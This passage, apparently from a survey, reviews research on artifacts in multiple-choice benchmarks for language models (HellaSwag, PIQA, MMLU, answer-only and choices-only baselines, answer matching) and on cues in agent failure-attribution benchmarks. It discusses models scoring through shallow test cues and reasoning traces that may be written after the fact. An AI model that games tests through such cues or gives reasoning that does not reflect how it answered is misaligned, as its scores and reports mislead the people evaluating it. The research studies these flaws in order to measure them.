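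The steep rise may have occurred because GPT, a model with 124 million parameters, wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings. A similarly trained model of about that size should assign GPT's sentences about the same probability as human ones, and the 117-million-parameter model scored only 29.2%. Larger models are better at judging which sentences a person would write. Chizhov and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash annotate all 10,042 validation questions, and it found utterly implausible wording in the wrong endings of 85.1% of them. One ending about car seats recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats". Gemini was given the correct answers, which may have biased it against the other endings, but it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other.

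Length is a less convincing explanation. Later tokens in a text are easier to predict, so averaging over tokens favors long endings, and Llama 3.2 1B was right on 72% of the questions where the right ending was the longest and 59% of the others. But this bias would raise the overall score only if right endings tended to be longer. In Chizhov and colleagues' own count, the right ending was the longest in 23% of questions, slightly less than the 25% expected by chance, and Hoffmann and colleagues also found no link between length and correctness.

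Hoffmann and colleagues take the rising answer-only scores as a warning about claims of progress. From the smallest model to the largest, the PIQA score rose by 17.9 points with the goal and by 13.0 points without it. They recommend that researchers judge common sense by the gap between the two scores, or else use a different score that builds the answer-only baseline in:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(y, x) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}$$

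This is the pointwise mutual information between an option and its question, the same measure Gururangan and colleagues computed between words and labels. An option scores higher the more the question raises its probability, so being probable regardless of the question does not raise its score.

Changing the scoring formula and prompt format can shift a model's accuracy more than removing the goal does. When Hoffmann and colleagues varied both for the 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy ranged from 62.5% to 78.7% on PIQA and from 50.8% to 70.5% on HellaSwag. The 16-point range on PIQA is twice the gap between that model's scores with and without the goal.

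On PIQA, the gap between full and answer-only accuracy is 7.4 points for the 7.1-billion-parameter model and 7.3 points for Gopher, which is about 40 times larger. By this measure, Gopher has no more physical common sense than the smaller model, but it may instead know more about objects and so need the goal less often. A model that has learned that nobody can tie a tin can shut will reject a solution that involves tying one, with or without the goal. This raises its answer-only score and may shrink its gap.

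Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of model size, and estimated that matching human accuracy would take 1.4 trillion parameters on HellaSwag, about 100 trillion on PIQA and over 2,000 trillion on WinoGrande. These forecasts were based only on size, and better-trained models have since outperformed them. Chizhov and colleagues measured 86.4% on PIQA for Gemma 3 12B, which has less than a twentieth of Gopher's parameters, and Ojastu and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly above humans on WinoGrande. Answer-only scores have risen too. Gemma matched Gopher on HellaSwag with 79.2%, but scored 64.6% without the question. On PIQA, it scored 77.1% without the goal.

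In the same tests, Gemma scored 49.8% on WinoGrande without the sentence, and Chizhov and colleagues call WinoGrande the only benchmark that withstands the check. But the options in this test contained only the candidate answers, not the words that follow the blank. A model comparing "trophy" with "suitcase" makes the same choice for both twins, which have opposite answers, so it must score exactly 50% on complete pairs. The result therefore doesn't show whether the words after the blank give the answer away.

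### Is a true association an artifact?

An answer-only model can exploit a defect in the data, such as the repetition in "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl", or use a fact about the world, such as that tin cans are rigid. Both count as answer-only bias in the scores above, and researchers disagree about whether they should.

Gardner and colleagues think no single word should predict the label in a test of understanding, not even "amazing" in film reviews. They accept that the word is useful to someone who only wants to sort the reviews.

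They also model how such cues arise. Start with a source in which a word goes equally often with both labels. A writer who comes across the word with the less expected label discards that item with probability *r* and takes another. In the resulting dataset, the word goes with the expected label in a share 1/(2 − *r*) of its items. If *r* is one half, the share is 67%, and if the writer always discards, it is 100%. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't reduce this share. It only makes the bias easier to detect, because a test for an artifact compares the observed share *p̂* with the unbiased share *p*₀ in units of standard error:

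$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

With two labels, a word that appears with one of them 52% of the time has a *z* of 0.4 if it occurs 100 times and 4 if it occurs 10,000 times. A large dataset will therefore contain many slightly biased words that fail the test.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue against taking this reasoning to its conclusion. Suppose a training set labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each of the four words occurs once with each label, so no single word is a cue. A model can still memorize the pairs, and if it learns that "very good" is positive, it will misjudge "not very good". If single words count as artifacts because context can reverse them, so do pairs and triples. But if a dataset is balanced for every combination of words, up to the length of its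 longest text, a model can learn nothing from it. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove all spurious cues and keep enough of the signal.

Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that a fully balanced dataset would be desirable. People leave much of what they mean unsaid, and readers fill it in with assumptions that usually hold. Someone who receives a gift is probably pleased, though they may dislike it. If a statue won't go into a suitcase, the statue is probably too big, though the suitcase may have compartments that keep out even a small one. Schwartz and Stanovsky call these assumptions fallbacks and argue that models should have them, except for social stereotypes, and should set them aside when the context contradicts them.

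Eisenstein also objects that the rule is unrealistic. Suppose every review consists of a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "the pizza wasn't disappointing". For neither the verb nor the adjective to predict the sentiment, reviewers would have to use negation in exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. Nobody writes like that, so words will predict labels even if the writers have no bias in any ordinary sense. Even in a dataset that met this condition, the adjective would help determine the sentiment, so a word that predicts nothing on its own can still affect the label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) likewise separates features that merely accompany a label from features the label depends on, and argues that models should not ignore features of the second kind or be trained on data in which those features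 are uninformative.

### Lions, pillows and vacuum cleaners

Rahman and Ng's collection includes the twin sentences "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators" and "The lions ate the zebras because they are meaty." Sakaguchi and colleagues mark this item as undesirable because "predators" is associated more often with lions than with zebras.

The item doesn't clearly break Gardner and colleagues' rule for single words, because "lions" and "zebras" are each the right answer in one twin and the wrong answer in the other. The cue is the combination of a candidate with the special word, which only Schwartz and Stanovsky's extended rule covers. To balance it, a dataset maker would need sentences with lions as a candidate in which "they are predators" refers to the other animal. "The lions avoided the crocodiles because they are predators" would work, but with zebras as the other animal,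 the sentence would have to be false. A balanced dataset of true sentences would therefore have to leave out the pair lions and zebras, and every other pair for which a plain fact decides the answer.

The association passes Eisenstein's criterion, which is whether changing the cue changes the answer. Replacing "predators" with "meaty" switches the answer from lions to zebras, so the word matters for the right reason. But the first clause fails the same criterion. If "ate" becomes "followed", the answer is still the lions, so the item can't test whether a model has understood what happened. The association is knowledge, but the item is still a poor Winograd schema, because the Winograd challenge was meant to use sentences in which the situation determines the answer.

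Bisk and colleagues built PIQA to test whether models trained only on text know how physical objects behave. They showed each worker a page from a website of do-it-yourself instructions, and the worker wrote a goal, a solution and a "trick", a similar solution that would fail. In about 60% of the items, the solution and the trick differ by only one or two words. Bisk and colleagues filtered the items with AfLite and checked that right and wrong solutions had similar lengths and vocabulary. These steps can't remove the tendency of deliberately bad instructions to be improbable.

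One PIQA goal is to make an outdoor pillow, and the options are to blow into a tin can or a trash bag and tie it with a rubber band. Hardly any goal would make the tin can the better choice, so a model can answer without knowing that the task is to make a pillow. Gardner and colleagues would have to treat the cue as an artifact, which could be balanced only by adding goals for which the tin can is correct. By Eisenstein's criterion the cue is legitimate, since swapping the can and the bag reverses the answer. It also reflects knowledge that PIQA is meant to measure, so a right answer without the goal doesn't count against this item as it does against the lion example.

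Another goal is to find something lost on the carpet. One option covers the end of the vacuum cleaner with a solid seal, and the other covers it with a hair net, which lets air through and catches the lost object. The right choice depends on the goal, since the solid seal would be better for checking the hose for leaks. A model that picks the hair net without seeing the goal is relying on some association that happens to be right, so on this item the answer-only baseline does detect a shortcut.

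Gopher's 73.2% includes correct answers on both kinds of item, as well as lucky guesses. It may also include items like the tin can, which the model gets right because it has rarely seen those words together, without having learned anything about rigidity. Rewriting some goals so that the other solution becomes correct, much as Srikanth and Rudinger did with premises, would separate the items that need the goal from those that don't. No rewritten goal would make the other solution correct for the pillow, which would show that the item tests facts about objects.

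HellaSwag is harder to defend. It asks which ending follows from a description, so the description should matter, as it does in a Winograd schema. A model may use a kind of common sense to reject endings that describe impossible events, but it needs no knowledge of the world to reject one that lists "vinyl" four times.

### Whether the scores carry over

If models answer these benchmarks using real knowledge, that knowledge should also help them on other tasks. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested this with 23 open models from six families, again scored by average log probability. They compared the models' results on WinoGrande, HellaSwag, Social IQa and PIQA with those on eight other tasks that depend on unstated knowledge, such as detecting sarcasm or understanding indirect requests.

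Model rankings on the benchmarks matched those on only a few of these tasks, most clearly a test of reasoning about a character's false beliefs and TRIP, a test of judging whether a sequence of physical events is possible. For these two tasks, adding commonsense scores to model size and general ability also improved predictions for a held-out family of models. However, after the researchers controlled for size, family and scores on other benchmarks, no individual correlation was statistically significant, and with 23 models only a very strong one could have been. Revised versions of the four benchmarks, with flawed items removed or reworded, predicted the other tasks no better than the originals.

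These results cover full scores, which mix answers that depend on the question with answers that don't. Applying the same method to answer-only scores would give direct evidence on whether those scores reflect knowledge or bias. If the models that do best on PIQA without its goals also did best on TRIP, beyond what their size and general ability predict, that would support counting the association between bags and rubber bands as knowledge. If answer-only scores on HellaSwag predicted only skill at spotting GPT's prose, that would support treating them as bias.

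## Choices-only tests of large language models, 2024 to 2026

### All the options at once

The answer-only baseline scores each option separately, so "trees" would get the same score whether the other options were minerals or garden plants. A choices-only test puts all the options into one prompt, without the question, and asks for the letter of the right one, so the model can compare them. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2026) includes the reasoning of a model that received only the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum. According to that reasoning, trees are the only renewable resource in the list and aluminum is the only metal, and a question about renewable resources is more likely, so the model picked trees. The original question was about renewable resources, so the answer was right.

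Answer-only scoring can detect a wrong option that is improbable as text, such as HellaSwag's list of four vinyls. A choices-only test can also detect a flaw in how the options relate to each other, such as a right answer that is the only one of its kind. But a choices-only score has more possible explanations, including differences in style between the options and a correct guess at the missing question.

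### Three explanations for a high score

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, tested four open models (LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2) on three benchmarks with four options per question: ARC (grade-school science), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and HellaSwag. Each prompt began with 5 to 25 solved examples, also without their questions. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark pairs, the model did significantly better than the majority baseline, which always gives the most frequent letter. The largest margin was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%. Gopher had scored 57.0% on HellaSwag with answer-only scoring, so seeing the endings side by side may not help much there, though these are different models.

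One explanation for the models' choices-only accuracy is that they had memorized the test sets. To test this, Balepur and colleagues showed the question but repeated the right answer four times, left the four options empty, or removed them. A model could then give the right letter only if it remembered it. Accuracy on these prompts exceeded the majority baseline only once, and barely. But the prompts can detect only a memorized letter. A model that remembered the text of the right answer would gain nothing from four identical options, yet it could still recognize that text among four different ones.

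The second explanation is that some options look right or wrong on their own. Balepur and colleagues showed the models one option at a time, without the question, and asked whether it was correct. To compare the results with four-way accuracy, they gave a model 1/*n* of a point if it accepted *n* options including the right one, nothing if it accepted only wrong ones, and 0.25 if it rejected all four. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all the options together, which suggests that they were comparing them. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better with single options. (Falcon did too badly to include.)

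The scoring rule exaggerates the benefit of comparison. Suppose a model is 90% confident in the right option and 60% confident in a wrong one. It accepts both and gets half a point, but if it had to choose one, it would pick the right option and get a full point. Some of the difference may therefore come from ranking the options more finely, which answer-only scoring also does, rather than from any relation between them.

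The third explanation is that the model infers the missing question from the options. Balepur and colleagues had each model write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this was about as accurate as the plain choices-only prompt, and on HellaSwag it was more accurate for three models. Replacing the invented question with a random one from the test set lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 cases, so the invented questions contained useful information.

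They then read 100 of LLaMA-2's invented questions for ARC, 50 from items where it had picked the right answer and 50 from items where it had not. In the first group, 43 questions could be answered with one of the options, and 18 of those (42%) had the same meaning as the original. In the second group, none matched. LLaMA-2 had therefore recovered the original question in about a third of the sampled items it got right. A person who used Google to answer the invented questions that were answerable but didn't match the original scored 0.293, barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing. Question inference therefore explains only some of the choices-only accuracy.

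### Models that reason before answering

Later models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger tested 12 models from six families, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and Super GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions. They ran every model with and without reasoning, giving it either the question and answer options or the options alone. With the question, reasoning significantly improved accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark (27 according to the paper's introduction). With the options alone, reasoning helped in 15. All the models scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

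The paper's appendix gives exact choices-only scores for six of the models:

| Model (options only, %) | ARC, no reasoning | ARC, reasoning | MMLU, no reasoning | MMLU, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 45.3 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 44.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.1 | 53.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.4 | 52.9 | 42.6 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.1 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 43.3 | 44.4 | 39.7 | 38.9 |
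| Command R | 45.3 | 44.4 | 38.8 | 40.4 |

The models reach most of their choices-only accuracy without any reasoning. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort from low to high made its reasoning much longer but improved its choices-only accuracy only slightly. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger infer that the models may solve these items in much the same way whether they reason briefly or at length. A result in their appendix weakens this inference a little, because longer reasoning didn't help much on the complete questions either.

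To find out how the models chose, one of the researchers read 180 reasoning traces for ARC, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3, half of them from correct answers. Five strategies emerged:

- recalling facts about an option, for instance that a statement is universally true;
- eliminating options that are false in themselves, such as one that has spiders eating grass;
- naming a property that some options share;
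- guessing the question and answering it;
- using a shallow cue, such as picking 1.5 because it is the "messiest" number.

A second researcher independently labeled 20 of the traces, with 93% agreement. Only the last strategy, using shallow cues, bypasses the skills that the questions are meant to test, and it was not the most common. In a regression on the ARC traces, its coefficient was −0.70, so a trace with a shallow cue had about half the odds of ending in a right answer. The paper also describes traces that contradict their own answer as a sign of failure, but the *p*-value in its table is 0.067, above the usual 0.05 threshold. On MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure.

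Balepur, Desai and Rudinger compared the guessed question with the original in each trace that contained a guess. Among these traces, the two questions had the same meaning in 83% of correct answers and 9% of wrong answers on ARC, and in 77% and 13% on MMLU. The gap is partly built in, because a model that picks aluminum when the right answer is trees will have guessed a question about metals, which can hardly match the original. Merely trying to guess the question did not predict success in the regression.

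### Whether the reasoning can be trusted

All this assumes that the written reasoning reflects how the model arrived at its answer. A model could instead pick "trees" because of a cue it doesn't mention and then write a question that fits. The invented question would still often match the original, because the four options leave few sensible questions to which "trees" is the answer.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger ran three checks. First, the models usually gave the same answer with reasoning as without it. Second, GPT-5 could tell more than 90% of the time from a trace which option the model had chosen. Third, they altered the options of 42 ARC questions that the models had answered correctly, by duplicating the right answer, adding a synonym of it, replacing it with nonsense such as "banana", or turning it into a false statement. In every case the model either changed its answer or mentioned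 the alteration.

A model that made up its reasoning afterwards would pass the first two checks, because its answer would stay the same and the invented reasoning would support it. The third check is better evidence, but it used alterations that any reader would notice. It does not show that a model would mention a slight difference in style between right and wrong options, the kind of cue that gives away HellaSwag's endings. The researchers treat the traces as "soft evidence", which seems right. The traces show that models can solve such items by legitimate means, but are weak evidence of how often they do.

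A shallow cue in a model's reasoning trace can help repair a test item. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat), and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine, reasoning that it was the only one not found in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly picked the glass bottle, and the options no longer gave away the answer.

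### Training a classifier on the options

The prompted models had seen at most a few examples from each benchmark. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) returned to the 2018 method and fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on only the options and their labels. They trained on each benchmark's training set if it had one. Otherwise, they trained on half of the test set and tested on the other half. The scores in the last column of the table are corrected for guessing in the same way as the answer-only scores above.

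| Benchmark | Random guessing (%) | Trained on options only (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| Super GPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |

Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted with only the answer options, and 41% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning gave the model a chance to learn patterns in how the wrong answers were written. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU from four options to ten, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong ones. The extra options were meant to make the questions harder, but they also made the right answer easier to recognize from the options alone.

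Two of the benchmarks are revisions meant to remove cues. TruthfulQA asks questions to which many people believe a false answer. According to Chandak and colleagues, Turner and Kurzeja showed in 2025 that picking the odd one out of its four options often gives the right answer. A second version, released later, has only one wrong option per question, so no option can be the odd one out. The fine-tuned classifier still got 83% right on it.

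GoldenSwag is the subset of HellaSwag that Chizhov and colleagues kept after removing faulty questions. Models prompted with only the answer options, without fine-tuning, do worse on it than on HellaSwag, as intended. But the fine-tuned classifier, which doesn't see the descriptions that the endings are supposed to follow, picks the right ending 93% of the time, compared with 87% on HellaSwag. As with the filter behind SWAG, the revision made the dataset harder for one kind of model but left cues that another kind could learn.

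### Replacing the options

Chandak and colleagues conclude that better wrong options won't solve the problem, because choosing among given answers is a different task from producing one. They propose answer matching instead. The model receives only the question and writes an answer, and a second model, which has the correct answer, decides whether the written answer matches it.

The first test used difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. It measured how far each way of grading Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the program on which problems the model had solved, using Scott's π, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Ordinary multiple choice scored 0.26, and 85% of its errors were problems the model got right only when it had the options. Asking about each option separately scored 0.43. Comparing the probabilities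 of the options, the method behind Gopher's commonsense scores, scored 0.07. Using the large model DeepSeek-V3 as a judge scored 0.72 when it didn't know the correct answer and 0.98 when it was given the correct answer to match against. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 on the same matching task.

People graded 800 free answers each for MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. When recent models graded by matching free answers to reference answers, they agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Grading by matching also changed the ranking of several models and lowered scores on GPQA-Diamond by more than 20 points.

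These results show that multiple choice overstates how often a model can produce the answer, but they don't show that choices-only cues are the reason. A model that works from the question can also score higher when it sees the options, because if it calculates a result that isn't among them, it can try again.

Answer matching also requires questions that make sense without the options and have a single correct answer. Filtering for such questions removed more than half of the items from the two science benchmarks and left a larger share of technical subjects. The restriction is more serious for commonsense benchmarks. There are many acceptable ways to continue a description of a woman trying to bathe a dog, or to achieve a goal such as making an outdoor pillow, so a matcher with one reference answer would reject many good answers. WinoGrande could be converted more easily, but removing its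 options would change little because the candidates are already in the sentence.

### What models gain from the options

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much the options help when the model also has the question. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Under the blind-guessing assumption described earlier, a model's free-text accuracy *A*_FT predicts its accuracy with *k* options. They subtract this prediction from the accuracy *A*_MC that the model actually achieves with the options:

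$$E = A_{MC} - \left(A_{FT} + \frac{1 - A_{FT}}{k}\right)$$

A model that scores 60% in free text should reach 70% with four options by guessing on the questions it can't answer. If it reaches 90%, *E*, the gain beyond guessing, is 20 points. Nearly every model had a positive *E*, and reasoning models generally had the largest. Before the correction for guessing, all models with more than about 50 billion parameters gained 30 to 40 points over free text. Reasoning models picked the option nearest to their own result on about 23% of the questions they got right with the options and wrong without them, so this strategy explains only part of the gain.

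Part of the gap may also come from correct free-text answers that the grading program rejected. The program required numerical answers to match to as many digits as the model reported, so a model that gave too many digits could lose the point. When given options, the model only had to recognize the right number.

Most models beat random guessing when given only the options, and the weakest reasoning model did better than the strongest model without reasoning. ARC, HellaSwag and PIQA were the easiest to answer this way. All but one of the reasoning models scored above 80% on PIQA, compared with 73.2% for Gopher when it saw only the answers. Like Gopher's gains over smaller models, this rise could reflect better knowledge of objects as well as better use of cues.

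Raman and colleagues tried two remedies. The first replaced one option with "no other option is correct", which was the right answer in one question out of *k*. When models saw only the options, this cut the lead of reasoning models over the others from 12.6 points to 5.3. But the reasoning models chose the new option 56% of the time, although it was right only 25% of the time, because many treated the strange task as a trick question. The smaller lead is therefore weak evidence that the cues had gone. The second remedy used harder wrong options, as in MMLU-Pro. Most models gained less from these options than from MMLU's, but reasoning models still gained more from MMLU-Pro's than other models did from MMLU's.

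*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* recommends a less drastic change than answer matching. Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to free-text performance if a model reasoned about the question before seeing the options and then had to pick one immediately. Most reasoning models can't be tested this way, because they start reasoning again as soon as they see the options. The 2026 ICML version, under the same title, adds that the wrong option a model picks often doesn't show what mistake it made, which matters to anyone who uses wrong answers for diagnosis.

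The disagreement with Balepur, Desai and Rudinger is mostly about what a choices-only score means, since both groups find that models do well without the question. A model that infers the question about renewable resources still needs to know which resources are renewable, which is what the item tests. Inferring the question doesn't raise the ordinary score, because the question is already given, but a shallow cue can raise it by supplying an answer the model doesn't know. Interpreting an ordinary score therefore depends on how many items a model answers correctly only because of such cues, which neither group measured directly.

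### BenchMarker

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) checks benchmarks by separating shortcuts from cases where models infer the missing question from the options. The toolkit has GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each item from the options alone and guess the question, then takes a majority vote. It flags an item as having a shortcut if the models pick the right option but the guessed question doesn't match the original, as judged by a language model. GPT-5 was the best judge, agreeing with human labels on 82% of 271 items.

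On TruthfulQA, the models got 83% of the sampled items right without the question, but under this rule the toolkit flagged only 6%, because the guessed question usually matched the real one. The flagged share was 23% for Social IQa, 31% for HellaSwag and 34% for GoldenSwag. The 83% figure is for prompted models on the original TruthfulQA, whereas Chandak and colleagues' identical figure is for a trained classifier on the second version.

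These shares include lucky guesses. Even if the options held no cues, a model would sometimes pick the right one, usually with the wrong question in mind, and the item would count as flawed. With four options, a majority of three models guessing independently would be right 16% of the time (10 cases in 64), and three models that always guess alike would be right 25% of the time. With Social IQa's three options, the figures are 26% and 33%. Luck alone could therefore produce Social IQa's 23%, which fits Gopher's near-chance answer-only score there. HellaSwag's 31% is higher than luck can explain.

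By the same calculation, the items flagged in MMLU-Pro contain more real cues than those flagged in MMLU, although the toolkit flagged 12% of the items in each. Luck accounts for only 3% to 10% with MMLU-Pro's ten options, compared with 16% to 25% with MMLU's four. This agrees with the higher corrected score of Chandak and colleagues' classifier on MMLU-Pro.

Balepur and colleagues then gave ten models the complete questions and compared the flagged items with the others:

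| Benchmark | Accuracy on flagged items (%) | Accuracy on other items (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 74 | 79 |
| PIQA | 86 | 92 |
| Social IQa | 80 | 80 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 78 |
| Super GPQA | 53 | 47 |
| All 12 benchmarks, items pooled | 77 | 77 |

If shortcuts inflated scores, models should do better on the flagged items, but they usually did slightly worse. Removing those items left the ranking of the ten models unchanged. The paper takes this as support for the view that choices-only success exaggerates the problem. However, lucky guesses among the flagged items would also hide an effect, as would high accuracy on the rest, since a model that already knows the answer gains nothing from a cue. Models did better on flagged items in only one benchmark in the table, Super GPQA, where they know the fewest answers. On the same benchmark, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found that some models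 without reasoning scored nearly as well from the options alone as from the whole question.

Other flaws mattered more. BenchMarker also checks whether an item appears on the web and whether it breaks any of 19 rules for writing exam questions. Models scored 75% on items that break two or more of the rules and 83% on the others, and removing the faulty items moved some models by up to two places in the ranking. Revising a benchmark can add such errors. In MMLU-Pro, the share of items with a supposedly wrong option that is correct rose from 10% to 22%. The answer to one question about how much an element's atomic number changes is "zero", but a language model had added "does not change" as a wrong option.

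### Locating an agent's mistake

In October 2026 two groups applied the same kind of check to failure-attribution benchmarks for agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, for example by calling tools. When it fails, developers want to know which step caused the failure. The benchmarks contain logs of failed runs with that step marked, and they score how often a method, usually another language model acting as a judge, identifies it.

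Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always picks the last step as the point of failure, without reading the log. It was right 67% to 96% of the time on their data. Their own collection uses simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, and in most of its failures the agent gave up. They replayed each failed run to find the first action after which the right outcome was no longer possible, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%). For the rest, they marked the point where the agent gave up, which is at the end by definition. On the failures that replay could confirm, the last-step rule did little better than chance.

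They compare this with the artifacts in natural language inference, but note that those cues were in the text, while this one is in the position of the label. The last-step rule is therefore closer to always giving the most common label in an inference dataset than to using a hypothesis-only model. They propose reporting a method's accuracy minus that of the best rule that always picks the first, middle or last step. To keep the comparison fair, they choose the rule on half of the runs and score it on the other half. By this measure, the methods they tested did no better than the best fixed rule on failures where the agent gave up, but several published systems kept a clear advantage on other data.

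Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found cues in the text as well. Who&When Pro, one of the benchmarks they examined, creates failures by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step that makes it err there. In one example, an agent declares a book ready to be placed although an earlier step shows that it has not found the book. Spotting the mistake should require comparing the two steps. Xu and Gao trained a simple word-counting classifier that scores each step by itself and picks the highest-scoring one. It found the faulty step in all 311 runs of an agent called ALFAgent and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another agent. GPT-4.1, reading the whole log, found it in 58.8% of the ALFAgent runs.

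ALFAgent's logs contain a second cue. The agent records no reasoning after the faulty step, so picking the last step with reasoning identifies the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs. Picking the final or next-to-last step is correct in only two runs, so a check of position alone would have found no bias in the dataset.

Xu and Gao then tested whether judges use the cue, as Srikanth and Rudinger had done with edited premises. They had a language model write plausible reasoning for the steps after the mistake, which moved the cue to the end of the log and left the mistake in place. GPT-4.1 lost 4.2 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9.0, so these judges had not depended much on where the reasoning stopped. Two smaller models that Xu and Gao had fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels scored 99.7% to 100% on the original logs, which would have put them 41 points above GPT-4.1 on a leaderboard. They lost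 31 to 99 points when the cue moved.

Cues of this kind seem to come mainly from planting the errors. Another benchmark, AFTraj, mixes planted errors with agents' own mistakes. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one turn at a time each got 82 of its 163 failures right, but only 36 were the same ones. The classifier was right on 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 was right on 48.1% and 54.5%. Their tie depends on the test set's share of planted errors, which is about two thirds. The difference between planted and natural errors may partly reflect subject matter, because all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural ones came from other tasks. But within a larger set of failures from a single kind of task, the words of a turn still helped to locate planted errors and not natural ones.
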